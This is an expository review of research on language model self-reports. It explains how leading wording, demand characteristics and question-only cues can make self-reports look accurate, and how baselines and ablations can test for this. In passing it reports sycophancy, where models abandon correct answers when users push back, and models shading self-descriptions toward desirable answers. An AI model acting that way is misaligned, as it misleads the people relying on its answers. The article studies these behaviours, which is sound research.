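# Question-wording cues as a shortcut in language model self-reports

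## How self-report experiments work and when wording can fake an accurate answer

In research on large language models, a self-report is a model's answer to a question about its own behaviour, preferences or internal state. A researcher may ask a chatbot how often it would give up a correct answer when a user objects, how happy it is on a scale from 0 to 9, or whether it likes taking risks. Language models learn by predicting how human writing continues, and developers then train them further to act as assistants, so they answer such questions fluently whether or not the answers are true.

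Accurate self-reports would be useful in practice. Behavioural tests cover only a small part of the situations a deployed model will meet, and developers may turn to the model's own account for the rest, as Blandfort and Pawar (2026) point out in *Strangers to Themselves*. In *Towards Evaluating AI Systems for Moral Status Using Self-Reports*, Perez and Long (2023) proposed self-reports as possible evidence on whether AI systems have desires, pain or other states that matter morally, but called the reports of existing models spurious. A model that outputs "I am in pain" may be repeating what people write, or what human raters rewarded during training.

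A wording cue is any feature of the prompt that shifts the answer independently of the disposition asked about, such as a leading phrase, the order of the options, or a hint in the text before the question. A disposition here means a stable tendency to behave in a certain way, which researchers measure from the model's behaviour, not from what it says. If the cue points to the right answer, a model can score well without any access to its own dispositions. Machine-learning researchers call this a shortcut.

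### From a known fact to a score

A self-report experiment needs a known fact about the model to check its answer against. The simplest way to get one is to measure the model's behaviour. Blandfort and Pawar put twelve models from six laboratories through nine behavioural evaluations. In the one on sycophancy, the tendency to go along with the user, they used exam questions from many subjects and recorded, for each subject, how often a model abandoned a correct answer after the user pushed back. They used these rates as the ground truth. They also estimated how well a perfect predictor could do given the noise in the rates, and excluded cases where behaviour was too noisy or too constant to rank. Otherwise, a poor score might mean only that there was nothing to predict.

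In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) tested self-reports about single responses. They ran a model on a prompt, recorded a property of the output, such as its second character or whether it was an even number, and separately asked the model to predict that property.

Researchers can also create the disposition by fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a chosen set of examples. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) instilled randomly drawn preferences, which a model could not infer from general knowledge, and used new choices to check that the training had worked. Another method, concept injection, changes the model's computation directly. The researcher adds a vector that represents a concept to the model's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers, and then asks whether the model notices anything. *Emergent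 Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, which applied this method to Anthropic's Claude models, requires a report to be accurate and also to depend causally on the state it describes, so that a different state would have produced a different report. A model may correctly describe itself as a transformer-based language model without meeting the second requirement, because its developers trained it to give that description and it did not inspect its own architecture.

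Researchers then ask the model the question, usually in a fresh context so that it cannot find the answer in its own earlier output. Binder and colleagues also did not let the model write out its reasoning before answering. They asked for a property of the response rather than the response itself, because a model could reproduce the response just by ignoring the words around the original prompt.

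Asking a model about its internal state can change that state. In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) built probes (simple linear readouts of a model's activations) for four affective states in eight models, and read them before and after a question such as how happy the model was at that moment. The question shifted the probe score by a median of 3.1 standard deviations, compared with the same point in a conversation that continued without it. A question about the length of the previous reply, which mentioned no feelings, shifted the score just as much. Where ratings and probe scores were correlated, the score before the question explained 2.0% of the variance in the ratings, and the score after it explained 13.6%. So a rating may well draw on something internal, but the question may have largely produced it.

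The last step is to compare the model's answer with the fact, and the meaning of a good score depends on the baseline. Binder and colleagues counted a model as failing if it did no better than always giving the most common answer to that type of question. If a model completes number sequences with an even number 80% of the time, always answering "even" is right 80% of the time and requires no self-knowledge. Plunkett and colleagues also asked the original models the same questions, before fine-tuning, to see how accurate ordinary guessing would be.

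### Demand characteristics

Psychologists had already met a version of this problem with human subjects. Orne (1962), in *On the social psychology of the psychological experiment*, described how readily people comply once they have agreed to take part in a study. Acquaintances asked to do five push-ups as a favour wanted to know why, while those who had first agreed to be in an experiment asked where. Subjects given about 2,000 sheets of random digits to add up were still working after five and a half hours, when the experimenter gave up.

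Orne's explanation was that people want to be good subjects. They treat the experiment as a problem to solve, working out what the experimenter hopes to find and responding in a way that supports it, mostly unconsciously. Orne called the cues that convey the hypothesis, taken together, demand characteristics. They include campus rumours, the person of the experimenter, and the procedure. For example, if subjects take the same test before and after a treatment, any student can see that the experimenter expects a change.

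Such cues can have surprisingly large effects. Orne suspected that some reported effects of sensory deprivation came from cues in the experimental setup, and his laboratory tested this by leaving out the deprivation. People sat for four hours in a well-lit room with comfortable chairs, ice water and a sandwich. One group had signed release forms and had a red panic button within reach. The other had no button and was told it was only a control group. Of 14 measures, 13 differed in the predicted direction, six of them significantly at a lenient 10% level.

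Orne thought that no experiment could be free of demand characteristics, but that researchers could study their effect. One method was to show people the whole procedure without running it and ask how they would have behaved. If their guesses match what real subjects did, demand characteristics alone may explain the result.

How much of this applies to people is debatable. *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026) cites a 2019 experiment by Mummolo and Peterson, with more than 12,000 participants, in which telling participants the hypothesis did not change the treatment effects. But a treatment effect is a difference between groups, so a cue that shifts both groups equally does not change it.

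Pikuliak (2024), in *On Using Self-Report Studies to Analyze Language Models*, argues that language models are even more susceptible than people to cues in a question's wording, because they generate whatever answer suits the prompt. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) notes that their training text contains detailed accounts of classic psychology experiments, including the expected results, and reports an effect that appears when and only when the prompt names the experiment. The models may recognise the study and act out the expected result, but it is still possible that the name simply works as an instruction.

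Personality questionnaires provide more direct evidence. Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, gave a 100-item questionnaire to models from four companies in batches of different sizes, each batch in a new session. GPT-4 scored as more outgoing, more conscientious and less neurotic when it answered 20 items at a time than when it answered one, by an average of 1.2 standard deviations of human scores. GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 could identify a personality survey from five items with over 90% accuracy, and telling GPT-4 that it was taking one had about the same effect as giving it five items. The items were the same throughout, but the prompts differed in how much evidence they contained that the model was taking a personality survey.

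Newer models' answers can be shifted too. Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, told nine models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, to answer in a way that would make a really good impression. On ordinary rating scales, every model shifted toward the desirable end of all five traits. The instruction was explicit, so the result shows how far the answers can move but leaves open how far they move under a normal question.

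### Three ways to test for a cue

A paraphrase ablation rewords a question to see whether the answer stays the same. Salecha and colleagues paraphrased their questionnaire and found similar levels of bias, which makes memorised items an unlikely explanation. But stability under paraphrase is weaker evidence than it seems, because a paraphrase of a leading question usually leads toward the same answer.

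A neutral-prompt ablation removes or replaces the suggestive text in a prompt and keeps everything else the same. *I Don't Miss You, but I Do* (2026) uses one with models that take both images and text. The experimenters asked each model to predict whether restoring a missing input would change its answer, then restored the input and checked. Their default prompt contained a clause that might have suggested "no change", so they reran the question in five wordings, including the default prompt without that clause, and graded all five against the same measured behaviour. Any difference in score therefore had to come from the wording.

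Counterfactual framing changes one thing in a question's wording or assumptions, such as whom it is about, so that an accurate report should change or stay the same in a known way. Blandfort and Pawar asked Llama-3.3-70B how often it would give in to pushback in a given exam subject, and then how often a capable AI assistant would. It answered 0% both times. The method depends on having the right expectation. If the model really does behave like the typical assistant, identical answers don't count against its report.

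### The arithmetic of a leading question

A small formula makes it possible to work out what a cue can and cannot achieve. Take two language models, one risk-seeking and one risk-averse, and ask each whether it likes risk. Suppose the probability of a yes is

P(yes) = sigmoid(b + d·x + c·w)

where sigmoid(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)) turns any number into a probability. Zero gives 50%, large positive numbers approach 100% and large negative ones approach 0%. The disposition is x, which is +1 for the risk-seeking model and −1 for the risk-averse one. The lean of the wording is w, +1 toward yes and −1 toward no. The remaining letters are strengths: b is a general readiness to say yes, d is self-knowledge (how far the real disposition moves the answer), and c is the pull of the wording. The values below are illustrative, with b = 0 throughout.

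| Self-knowledge and pull | Wording | Risk-seeking model right | Risk-averse model right | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| d = 0, c = 1.5 | leans to yes for both | 82% | 18% | 50% |
| d = 0, c = 1.5 | matched to each model | 82% | 82% | 82% |
| d = 1, c = 1.5 | leans to yes for both | 92% | 38% | 65% |
| d = 1, c = 1.5 | leans to no for both | 38% | 92% | 65% |
| d = 1, c = 0 | no effect | 73% | 73% | 73% |
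| d = 0, c = 1.5 (seeking) or 0 (averse) | leans to yes for both | 82% | 50% | 66% |
| d = 0, c = 1.5 (seeking) or 0 (averse) | leans to no for both | 18% | 50% | 34% |

Suppose two models, one risk-seeking and one risk-averse, have no self-knowledge and are asked a question that leans toward yes, such as "You enjoy a gamble, don't you?" Each says yes with probability sigmoid(1.5), or 82%. Yes is correct for the risk-seeking model, so anyone who tested only that model would report that it has self-knowledge. The risk-averse model is right only 18% of the time, when it says no. Their average accuracy is 50%, which is chance.

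This does not hang on the numbers chosen. Write m for the part that the two models share, b + c·w. Average accuracy over the pair is then

½ + ½·[sigmoid(m + d) − sigmoid(m − d)]

and with d = 0 the terms in the bracket cancel, whatever m is. A cue of any strength, put to both models and pulling both equally, earns nothing. It cannot by itself tell two models apart.

With some self-knowledge (d = 1), average accuracy rises to 65%, whichever answer the wording favors. It would be 73% if the wording had no effect. A fixed cue therefore lowers accuracy when the model has real self-knowledge, and an experimenter who asks a strongly leading question may understate what the model can report.

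A cue can fake accuracy only if it avoids this cancellation, most simply when the experiment tests only one direction. Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, describes the limiting case in experiments that ask models whether someone has altered their internal computation. A model that always reports a change has a perfect raw detection rate, but it also reports a change on every sham run, where the experimenter altered nothing, so its discrimination is exactly at chance. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) guards against the same error in logic questions by pairing each question with its negation, so that a model with a total bias toward one answer scores 0. Knowing the usual direction of the bias would not be enough, because some models lean strongly to yes and others strongly to no.

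Wording that varies with the correct answer is harder to spot. Suppose the prompt for the risk-seeking model mentions boldness and the prompt for the risk-averse model mentions prudence. Then w equals x, and both models score 82% even though d is still 0. Testing both directions doesn't help, because c·w is now c·x, which the answers can't distinguish from d·x. An experimenter could do this unintentionally by writing each prompt with the model's trait in mind.

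The remaining way to fake an accurate answer is through training. Both models again get the same question, which leans toward yes, and d stays at 0, but the training that made one model risk-averse also made it stop responding to the cue, so its c is 0. The average is 66%, almost the same as with real self-knowledge. When the question leans toward no instead, the average is still 65% with real self-knowledge but drops to 34% with the trained change in responsiveness.

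Training changes how models respond to hints of this general sort. In *Represented but misread* (2026), models judged whether texts were AI-written after the prompt stated what share of them were. In five of six model families, the models gave that share too little weight before post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant, and too much weight after it. Post-training is a far broader intervention than fine-tuning on a single preference, and how often the narrower kind has such side effects would have to be measured separately.

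Training or an injected vector may also raise b, making one model more likely to say yes to any question. Ferrara cites earlier work that found this kind of shift toward yes under injection. Reversing the lean would not reveal the shift, because on this one question a difference in b between the models has the same effect as d. Also asking "Do you avoid risk?" would reveal it, because yes is then the wrong answer for the risk-seeking model.

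The formula also shows what each ablation can test. A neutral prompt sets c·w to 0, which removes the whole advantage of matched wording. A paraphrase that still leans toward the same answer keeps c·w, so it doesn't expose the effect of the wording. Asking about someone else should remove d·x but leave c·w in place, so any accuracy that remains comes from something other than self-knowledge.

### A wrong level and a false accuracy

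A cue that moves all answers up or down produces a different fault from one that makes answers look informed when they are not. Signal-detection theory, which *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) applies to language models, has a separate measure for each. Let H be the share of yeses where yes is correct, F the share of yeses where no is correct, and z the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. Then

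sensitivity = z(H) − z(F)

criterion = −½·[z(H) + z(F)]

Sensitivity measures how well the answers separate the two cases. The criterion measures the respondent's general lean toward yes or no, and is negative for a respondent who says yes easily. For the pair of models with d = 1 and c = 1.5, sensitivity is 1.12 under both wordings, while the criterion changes from −0.87 to +0.87 when the lean reverses.

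Sensitivity and the criterion are nearly this separate in real models. *Represented but misread* raised the stated share of AI texts from 20% to 80%, and the criterion moved toward "AI" in 48 of 72 comparisons. In the other 24, the model gave almost every text the same answer at either share, so the criterion had no room to move. Sensitivity changed by 0.14 on average, in no consistent direction, and the change was distinguishable from zero in 28 of the 72 comparisons.

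When answers are rates rather than yes or no, Blandfort and Pawar replace sensitivity with correlation and the criterion with the average signed error. A model that put each of its rates exactly 20 points too low would have a perfect correlation and a signed error of −0.20. Its reports would be biased but still very useful, because a researcher who knew the bias could add the 20 points back. When the models they tested were given only a description of the situation, their self-reports were 0.19 too low on average and correlated with behaviour at +0.04, so correcting the bias would have done almost nothing to make them useful.

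Reducing a model's shift toward desirable answers can make its answers match an assigned profile less well. Okada and colleagues gave their models 50 invented personas with known trait scores, which let them measure the shift separately from how well the answers matched the persona. On rating scales, the shift was significant in all 45 combinations of model and trait. When the models instead had to choose between two equally desirable statements, the shift remained significant in 4 combinations, but the answers matched the assigned profiles somewhat less well.

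## What shortcut-learning research predicts, and whether the question alone gives the answer

A question's topic can reveal the answer even when the wording doesn't favor yes or no. Suppose a researcher asks a language model whether it can name the capital of France, and then whether it can name the birthplace of a minor eighteenth-century engraver. For nearly every model, the correct answers would be yes to the first question and no to the second, and a person could guess those answers without knowing which model was asked. The topic acts like the matched wording in the formula above, because it varies with the correct answer.

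Dataset builders have dealt with this problem for years, mostly in tests unrelated to self-knowledge. Their standard check is to train a predictor on a part of the input that should not be enough to answer. For self-reports, this predictor is a question-only baseline, which tries to guess the correct report from the question without seeing the model's internals or behaviour. If the baseline does as well as the model, the model's score alone is not evidence of self-knowledge.

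### Shortcuts in language datasets

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) argued in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* that many seemingly unrelated failures of neural networks are symptoms of one problem. A network learns a rule that works on its training data and on test data from the same source. But the rule relies on a feature its designers did not intend it to use, and it fails when that feature no longer predicts the right answer. In one of their examples, a network seemed to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays but did badly on scans from new hospitals. It had learned to recognise the hospitals, partly from a metal token visible in the scans, and this helped it predict pneumonia because some hospitals had more pneumonia patients. Animals take shortcuts too. Rats that seemed to distinguish the colours in a maze were smelling the paint.

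The best-studied language case is natural language inference, in which a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. In 2018 Gururangan and colleagues, and separately Poliak and colleagues, trained classifiers on the hypotheses alone. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) recounts that such classifiers beat chance, even though the task is ill-defined without the premise. On SNLI, a large inference dataset, Gururangan's simple classifier was right about 67% of the time, while always giving the same answer would have been right about a third of the time. The classifier could do this because many of the crowd workers who wrote the hypotheses used "no" or "nobody" to contradict the premise, which made negation a good sign of contradiction whatever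 the premise was. Researchers call such traces of the writing process annotation artifacts.

A successful baseline of this kind shows that a cue exists but not, as *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) points out, that a model given both sentences uses it. To test that, researchers need examples in which the cue points to the wrong answer. McCoy and colleagues built a set of these, called HANS, in 2019. They suspected that models treated a premise as entailing any hypothesis made up of words from the premise, so they included pairs where that rule fails. For example, "The judge thanked the lawyer" does not entail "The lawyer thanked the judge." Models that did well on ordinary test data usually got such pairs wrong.

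Other researchers edited existing examples. Gardner and colleagues (2020) had dataset authors make small changes to test items, typically ones that change the right answer. Model performance fell by up to 25% on some of these "contrast sets". Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2020) had people turn positive film reviews negative, and negative ones positive, with as few changes as possible. Classifiers trained only on the originals did badly on the rewrites, but those trained on both versions relied less on incidental words. Counterfactual framing applies the same idea to self-reports.

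### The same problem in tests of large models

Large language models often answer a test without training on examples from it, so they have less opportunity to learn the habits of one group of crowd workers. But the tests still contain cues, and a large model can use its broad general knowledge to exploit them.

The closest case to self-report is hallucination prediction, in which a small classifier reads a model's internal state after the model has read a factual question and predicts whether the answer will be right. Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025) argue in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* that the internal state also contains information about the question, so good predictions need not mean that the model registers what it knows. When they sorted one dataset by domain, Llama-3-8B's rate of correct answers was skewed toward 0 or 1 in each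 domain, so a classifier could do well by recognising the domain. The form of the question also helps the classifier, because a guess between two options is right half the time, while a guess at an open question is almost always wrong.

Some tests of self-knowledge use the same answer key for every model. Seo and colleagues describe one such dataset, SelfAware, which labels questions as answerable or unanswerable. It labels "Do you like to go to the mountains?" as unanswerable for small models, large models and people alike. Sorting these questions correctly takes reading comprehension, and the correct labels don't depend on what the respondent knows about itself.

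To separate the two sources of information, Seo and colleagues propose a subtraction:

self-knowledge ≈ accuracy with question and model information − accuracy with question information only

They found that existing methods rely heavily on the question by this measure. The predictors that relied on it most also transferred poorly to other data. The subtraction is biased because it attributes any information shared by the question and the model's state entirely to the question. A small remainder therefore doesn't prove that the model's state was uninformative.

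A question-only baseline can be very crude. *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (2026) uses 19 surface features of a question, including its word count, its reading level and whether it is a "what" or a "why" question, to help predict whether a model will answer correctly. In other tests, a baseline can succeed using only the position of the answer. Some benchmarks present the record of an AI agent's failed attempt at a task and ask at which step it went wrong. For τ-bench, one such benchmark, *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports that replaying the run could verify a decisive step in only 11.1% of failures. The remaining labels followed a convention. Where few failures had a real decisive step, the labelled step was nearly always the point at which the agent gave up, so a rule that always picked the last step was almost always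 right. On the failures with a verified step, rules based on position fell to near chance.

Self-reports have produced a similar case. Comsa and Shanahan had reported that a language model could identify its own temperature, a setting that controls how randomly it chooses each word. Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) examined this more closely in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*. As Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues (2026) recount in *In-Context Neurofeedback*, the model generally reported a high temperature after writing a "crazy" sentence and a low one after a "factual" sentence, whatever the real setting. It was no more accurate than a different model inferring the temperature from the same prompt and text. In everyday use, higher temperatures do tend to produce stranger text, so style works as a cue to temperature until an experimenter varies the two separately.

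The older finding that a simple predictor can do well on a serious test has held up, but it doesn't show whether a particular large model uses the same cue. *Auditing Failure Attribution* tests this by editing the record of an agent's run to move a cue while leaving the error in place, so any change in the model's verdict must come from the cue.

### What a shortcut predicts for self-reports

The formula for a leading question turns these cases into predictions. Suppose a cue points to the right answer on a share q of the questions and to the wrong answer on the rest. With no general readiness to say yes (b = 0), a model's expected accuracy is

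accuracy = q·sigmoid(d + c) + (1 − q)·sigmoid(d − c)

where d is again the strength of self-knowledge and c the pull of the cue. The values below are illustrative.

| Cue is right on | No self-knowledge, moderate pull (d = 0, c = 1.5) | No self-knowledge, strong pull (d = 0, c = 3) | Some self-knowledge, moderate pull (d = 1, c = 1.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% of questions | 82% | 95% | 92% |
| 90% of questions | 75% | 86% | 87% |
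| 50% of questions | 50% | 50% | 65% |
| 0% of questions | 18% | 5% | 38% |

When the cue is right on 90% of the questions, a model with no self-knowledge and a strong response to the cue scores 86%, and a model with some self-knowledge scores 87%. Almost no experiment could detect a difference that small. If the experimenter makes the cue right only half the time, the first model's score falls to 50% and the second's to 65%. We should expect a fall to 50% from a model that uses only the cue, and a smaller fall from one that follows the cue but also has some self-knowledge.

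In the formula, accuracy depends on how often the cue is right, not on which questions the experimenter asks. A shortcut should therefore carry over to any new questions that share the cue. Testing on unseen questions is the usual safeguard, but it is rather weak because unseen questions from the same source nearly always share the cue.

A larger model won't necessarily do better either. If scale mainly strengthens the response to cues, say from c = 1.5 to c = 3, accuracy rises from 82% to 95% where the cue is always right, stays at 50% where it is uninformative, and drops from 18% to 5% where it is always wrong. The larger model would then look more self-aware on a test where the cue is always right. Scale may also strengthen self-knowledge, and only questions where the cue doesn't point to the right answer can show which has grown. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection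 From the Inside*, found that even before any training on preferences, the reports of all but their smallest model matched its choices better than chance, and the match improved with size. They suspect that common sense shapes both the choices and the reports. Assigning preferences at random removes that cue.

A baseline's failure is harder to interpret than its success. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (2019) demonstrates this by planting a cue in natural language inference examples. The cue consists of one code word in the premise and another in the hypothesis, chosen so that only the two together reveal the label. The example below has the same structure, with letters in place of the code words.

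| | Hypothesis word X | Hypothesis word Y | Hypothesis word Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premise word A | entails | neither | contradicts |
| Premise word B | neither | contradicts | entails |
| Premise word C | contradicts | entails | neither |

The premise word A alone leaves all three labels equally likely, as does every other single word. A baseline that sees only one of the two sentences therefore stays at chance, while a model that reads both can get every label right without understanding either. The survey *Beyond Leaderboards* (2020) concludes more generally that near-chance results on partial input do not guarantee that the data is free of cues.

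Self-report experiments could easily contain such a combination. For example, risk-seeking models might get prompts set in a casino and risk-averse models prompts set in an insurance office, with half the questions about seeking risk and half about avoiding it. Neither the setting nor the question gives the answer alone, but together they do, because yes is the right answer about seeking risk in the casino and about avoiding it in the office. A classifier that adds up evidence word by word would miss this pattern, but a language model could work it out.

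Another language model is a stronger baseline than a simple classifier because it has much the same general knowledge as the model being tested. Blandfort and Pawar asked other models about themselves and found that the average of their answers predicted a given model's behaviour better than its own answers did, with a correlation of +0.35 against +0.24. Averaging probably helped by removing some noise, but the other models had no access to the model whose behaviour was being predicted.

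### Labels made from hidden states

Asking a model about its activations might seem to avoid these problems, because activations are internal. *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (Ji-An, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) describes such a test, based on neurofeedback, a technique in which people watch a live readout of their own brain activity and learn to change it.

They took sentences from a dataset called ETHICS, each a first-person description of moral or immoral behaviour, and ran them through a language model. For each sentence s they averaged the activations at one layer over all its tokens (the words and word fragments a model processes), which gives a vector h(s). They then chose a direction v in the space of activations and computed a score:

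score(s) = v · h(s)

High scores became label 1 and low scores label 0. The prompt showed the model a series of labeled sentences, then a new sentence whose label it had to predict. The prompt didn't explain the labels, so the model had to infer their meaning from the examples.

The choice of v determines what the label means. For one set of tests, Ji-An and colleagues fitted a logistic regression, a simple classifier, to separate moral from immoral sentences by their activations, and used the direction it found as v. For the other tests, they used principal components, directions ranked by how much of the variation in the activations they account for. Most of these had little to do with morality.

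Llama-3.1-8B predicted the labels better with more examples. It learned the moral direction fastest and best, and did better on the early principal components than on the late ones, but it performed well below an ideal observer of the activations. Ji-An and colleagues concluded that models can monitor a small part of their own activations.

Ordinary text classification is a much simpler explanation that fits the result for the moral direction. If label 1 mostly goes to moral sentences, a model can pick up that pattern from the examples, classify the new sentence as moral or not, and answer accordingly. Ji-An and colleagues acknowledge that their labels correlate with the dataset's own moral labels, but respond that only the labels derived from activations are accessible inside the model. However, the model doesn't need access to the dataset's labels, because it can classify the sentence from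 its text.

They also write that they do not claim to reveal abilities beyond those of standard in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from examples in its prompt. They see the method's advantage as precision, since an experimenter can pick any direction and measure how well the model reports it. Some of the disagreement is therefore about whether such reporting should be called metacognition, the monitoring of one's own cognitive processes.

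### A classifier that sees only the input

In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) reproduced the experiment and added the missing baseline. They trained a linear classifier to predict the labels, which came from the activations of later layers, using only layer-0 embeddings. These are the vectors a model looks up for its tokens before any layer processes them. At this stage a word has the same vector in every sentence, so the classifier's input contained information about the words but none about what the model went on to compute from them.

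The researchers trained the classifier on 100 to 400 labelled sentences and gave the language model prompts with up to 499, so that they could compare the two at the same number of examples. They repeated this with 100 random samples for the 8-billion-parameter model and 50 for the 70-billion-parameter model. The classifier matched or beat the language model's own predictions. For some other models, it could predict labels derived from the first principal component almost perfectly, so at least that direction can be read from the input, even though nobody chose it for its meaning.

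Although the labels came from hidden states, the question's wording was enough to predict them. The language model may have relied on that wording too, but a model with perfect access to its activations would also have scored well, and this comparison can't distinguish the two.

As a control, Singh and colleagues randomly permuted the moral labels across sentences before fitting the logistic regression. The regression still finds a direction in the model's activations, and projecting a sentence's activations onto it gives a label that depends on the model's internal state but no longer tracks whether the sentence is moral. A model could in principle learn these labels by monitoring its activations, but judging whether the sentences are moral would not help it.

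Performance fell to around chance in both the 8-billion-parameter and 70-billion-parameter models, as would be expected if they relied on a shortcut.

The control may be hard for reasons unrelated to introspection. An arbitrary direction among thousands of dimensions is difficult to identify from a few hundred examples, even for an observer who sees every activation. A reviewer also pointed out that the original experiment had fewer examples than dimensions, so Singh and colleagues repeated the comparison with a version of Qwen-2.5-7B that accepts very long prompts and could therefore be given enough examples. The model again did well on the moral labels and poorly on the permuted ones.

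That answers the worry about the number of examples but not every version of the objection. Ji-An and colleagues had already found that some directions are much harder to report than others, and a model might be able to access a few directions but not an arbitrary one. The control makes text classification the more likely explanation for success on the moral direction, but it doesn't rule out this limited access, which needs another test.

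### Belief dominance

The same problem arose in a study with more complicated labels, *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues, 2026), which gave models questions together with a false suggestion. One prompt contains the claim, attributed to Encyclopedia Britannica, that Fiat manufactured the Infiniti QX, followed by a question about who manufactured it. The model has two candidate answers, Nissan from its training and Fiat from the prompt.

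To measure how strongly each candidate figures in the model's computation, Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues let the model reason and answer, and saved its activations along the way. They inserted each saved activation into a separate prompt that makes the model describe whatever the activation represents, and checked whether the candidate's name came up. The belief dominance of an answer is the share of activations, over all positions and the chosen layers, for which it did:

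belief dominance = (activations that yield the answer) / (positions × layers)

The scores were sorted into low, middle and high. A new prompt then gave the model 30 questions with their labels, ten from each class, and asked it to predict the label of another question without answering it. Random guessing would be right 33% of the time. On factual questions, Gemma-3-27B was right 42% to 48% of the time and Llama-3.3-70B 46% to 54%. On a harder task about what a pronoun refers to, Gemma was right 39% to 43% of the time and Llama barely beat chance.

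The label describes an earlier run in which the model reasoned to an answer. The model does no such reasoning in the prediction task, so even perfect access to its current activations would not give it what the label describes. It would have to predict how the earlier run went, and features of the question may be the best basis for that prediction.

Singh and colleagues tested this on the 900 factual prompts from the original study. Their classifier received only the layer-0 embeddings of two names, either the subject of the question and the false answer, or the true answer and the false answer. Its input did not indicate whether the suggestion came from an encyclopedia or an anonymous Reddit post, although Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues had shown that the source shifts belief dominance. In the original test, where the three classes differ in size, the model's predictions from examples scored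 0.46 in one of the comparisons for Llama, and the classifier scored 0.50. With classes of equal size, the accuracies were as follows.

| | Llama, true answer | Llama, false answer | Gemma, true answer | Gemma, false answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the same label | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Model, from 30 examples | 0.47 | 0.39 | 0.45 | 0.41 |
| Classifier, subject and false answer | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
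| Classifier, true and false answer | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.48 |

The classifiers score higher in all eight comparisons, by 0.02 to 0.15. The gap for Llama's true answer is no larger than the variation between repeated runs. Llama's own two scores went from 0.46 and 0.54 to 0.47 and 0.39 after Singh and colleagues equalised the classes, so part of its original margin over chance came from the uneven class sizes.

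Singh and colleagues suspect that the cue is simply how often a name occurs in text. Earlier studies linked frequency both to how well models recall a fact and to how likely they are to follow a contrary claim in the prompt. For example, a model that has learned little about an obscure painter will probably repeat a false statement about where he worked.

The table shows that two names, without any context, carry at least as much information about the label as the model's answers did. But the classifier trained on 450 prompts and the model had 30 examples, so this comparison is less even than the one for the moral labels, and the table can't show that the model used its examples poorly.

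Equal accuracy can also conceal a difference in which items each gets right. *Auditing Failure Attribution* uses a simple identity for such comparisons, in which a gain is an item that the model gets right and the baseline gets wrong, and a loss is the reverse:

model accuracy − baseline accuracy = gains − losses

If the model scores 2 points below the classifier, it may have 2% losses (items only the classifier got right) and no gains (items only the model got right), or 30% losses and 28% gains. Many gains might mean that the model has information the classifier lacks, though lucky guesses also produce gains. Overall accuracies can't show whether the model has that information, but a researcher could check whether it gets more than one in three right on the items the classifier missed.

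Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues anticipated the objection that the models were only pattern matching, and tested it. They kept the text of the question fixed and injected an activation that encoded the false answer. They reasoned that if a model relied on the surface of the text, its predictions should stay the same. In Gemma, on factual questions, the share of "high" predictions for the false answer rose from 17% to 47%, and the share of "low" predictions fell from 54% to 20%. Predictions for the true answer moved in the opposite direction, but by less. Llama's predictions also shifted on the factual questions, but not on the pronoun task.

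This excludes a rule that operates on the text alone. But a language model can use the text only through its activations, which is the basis of Singh and colleagues' reply. Suppose the model estimates the label from how familiar or prominent the false answer is. Injecting a vector for the false answer would then disturb that estimate and change the prediction, without any monitoring of belief. The injection shows that the representation of the false answer affects the report, which follows from both accounts.

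Steinmetz Yalon and Geva shared their data with Singh and colleagues and answered questions about their method, so the re-analysis uses the original belief-dominance scores.

### Privileged access

Singh and colleagues conclude from these results that any test of introspection needs labels that depend on the model's hidden states and that nobody can recover from the input alone. They express this requirement using mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. The label y should have low mutual information with the input t and high mutual information with the hidden states h.

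No ordinary run of a model could meet this requirement if it is taken literally. The hidden states are a fixed function of the input, so anyone with the input, a copy of the model and enough computing power could reproduce both the states and the label exactly. The requirement makes sense only relative to an outsider with limited resources. Song and colleagues include this limit in their definition, which counts a process as introspection if it yields information about internal states more reliably than any process a third party could run with the same amount of computation or less. A linear classifier on layer-0 embeddings takes far less computation than a run of a 70-billion-parameter model, so the model clearly fails the test when the classifier does as well.

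Passing would not be enough for Singh and colleagues either. A model that labels a film review as positive reads the label off its hidden states, and nobody calls that introspection. They argue that introspection in the strong sense requires a second process that represents the first, and that showing this takes evidence about mechanism as well as behaviour. They concede that they have no direct test for it, partly because philosophers disagree about what makes one state a representation of another. They extend the argument to experiments in which researchers inject a concept and ask whether the model noticed. Their point about classifiers, that the labels were predictable from the input, does not depend on the stronger requirement of a second process.

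Researchers can meet the weaker requirement by breaking the link between the text and the target, for example by training randomly drawn preferences into models, as Plunkett and colleagues did. The second half of Ji-An's study concerned control. The model had to write a sentence that would produce activations typical of a given label, and Aoki and colleagues point out that it could succeed by writing something obviously kind. In some trials, Ji-An and colleagues overwrote the model's sentence with an unrelated one and still found an effect, though a much smaller one. Aoki and colleagues object that the model may already have been planning a sentence of the right sort, and that its activations could reflect that plan.

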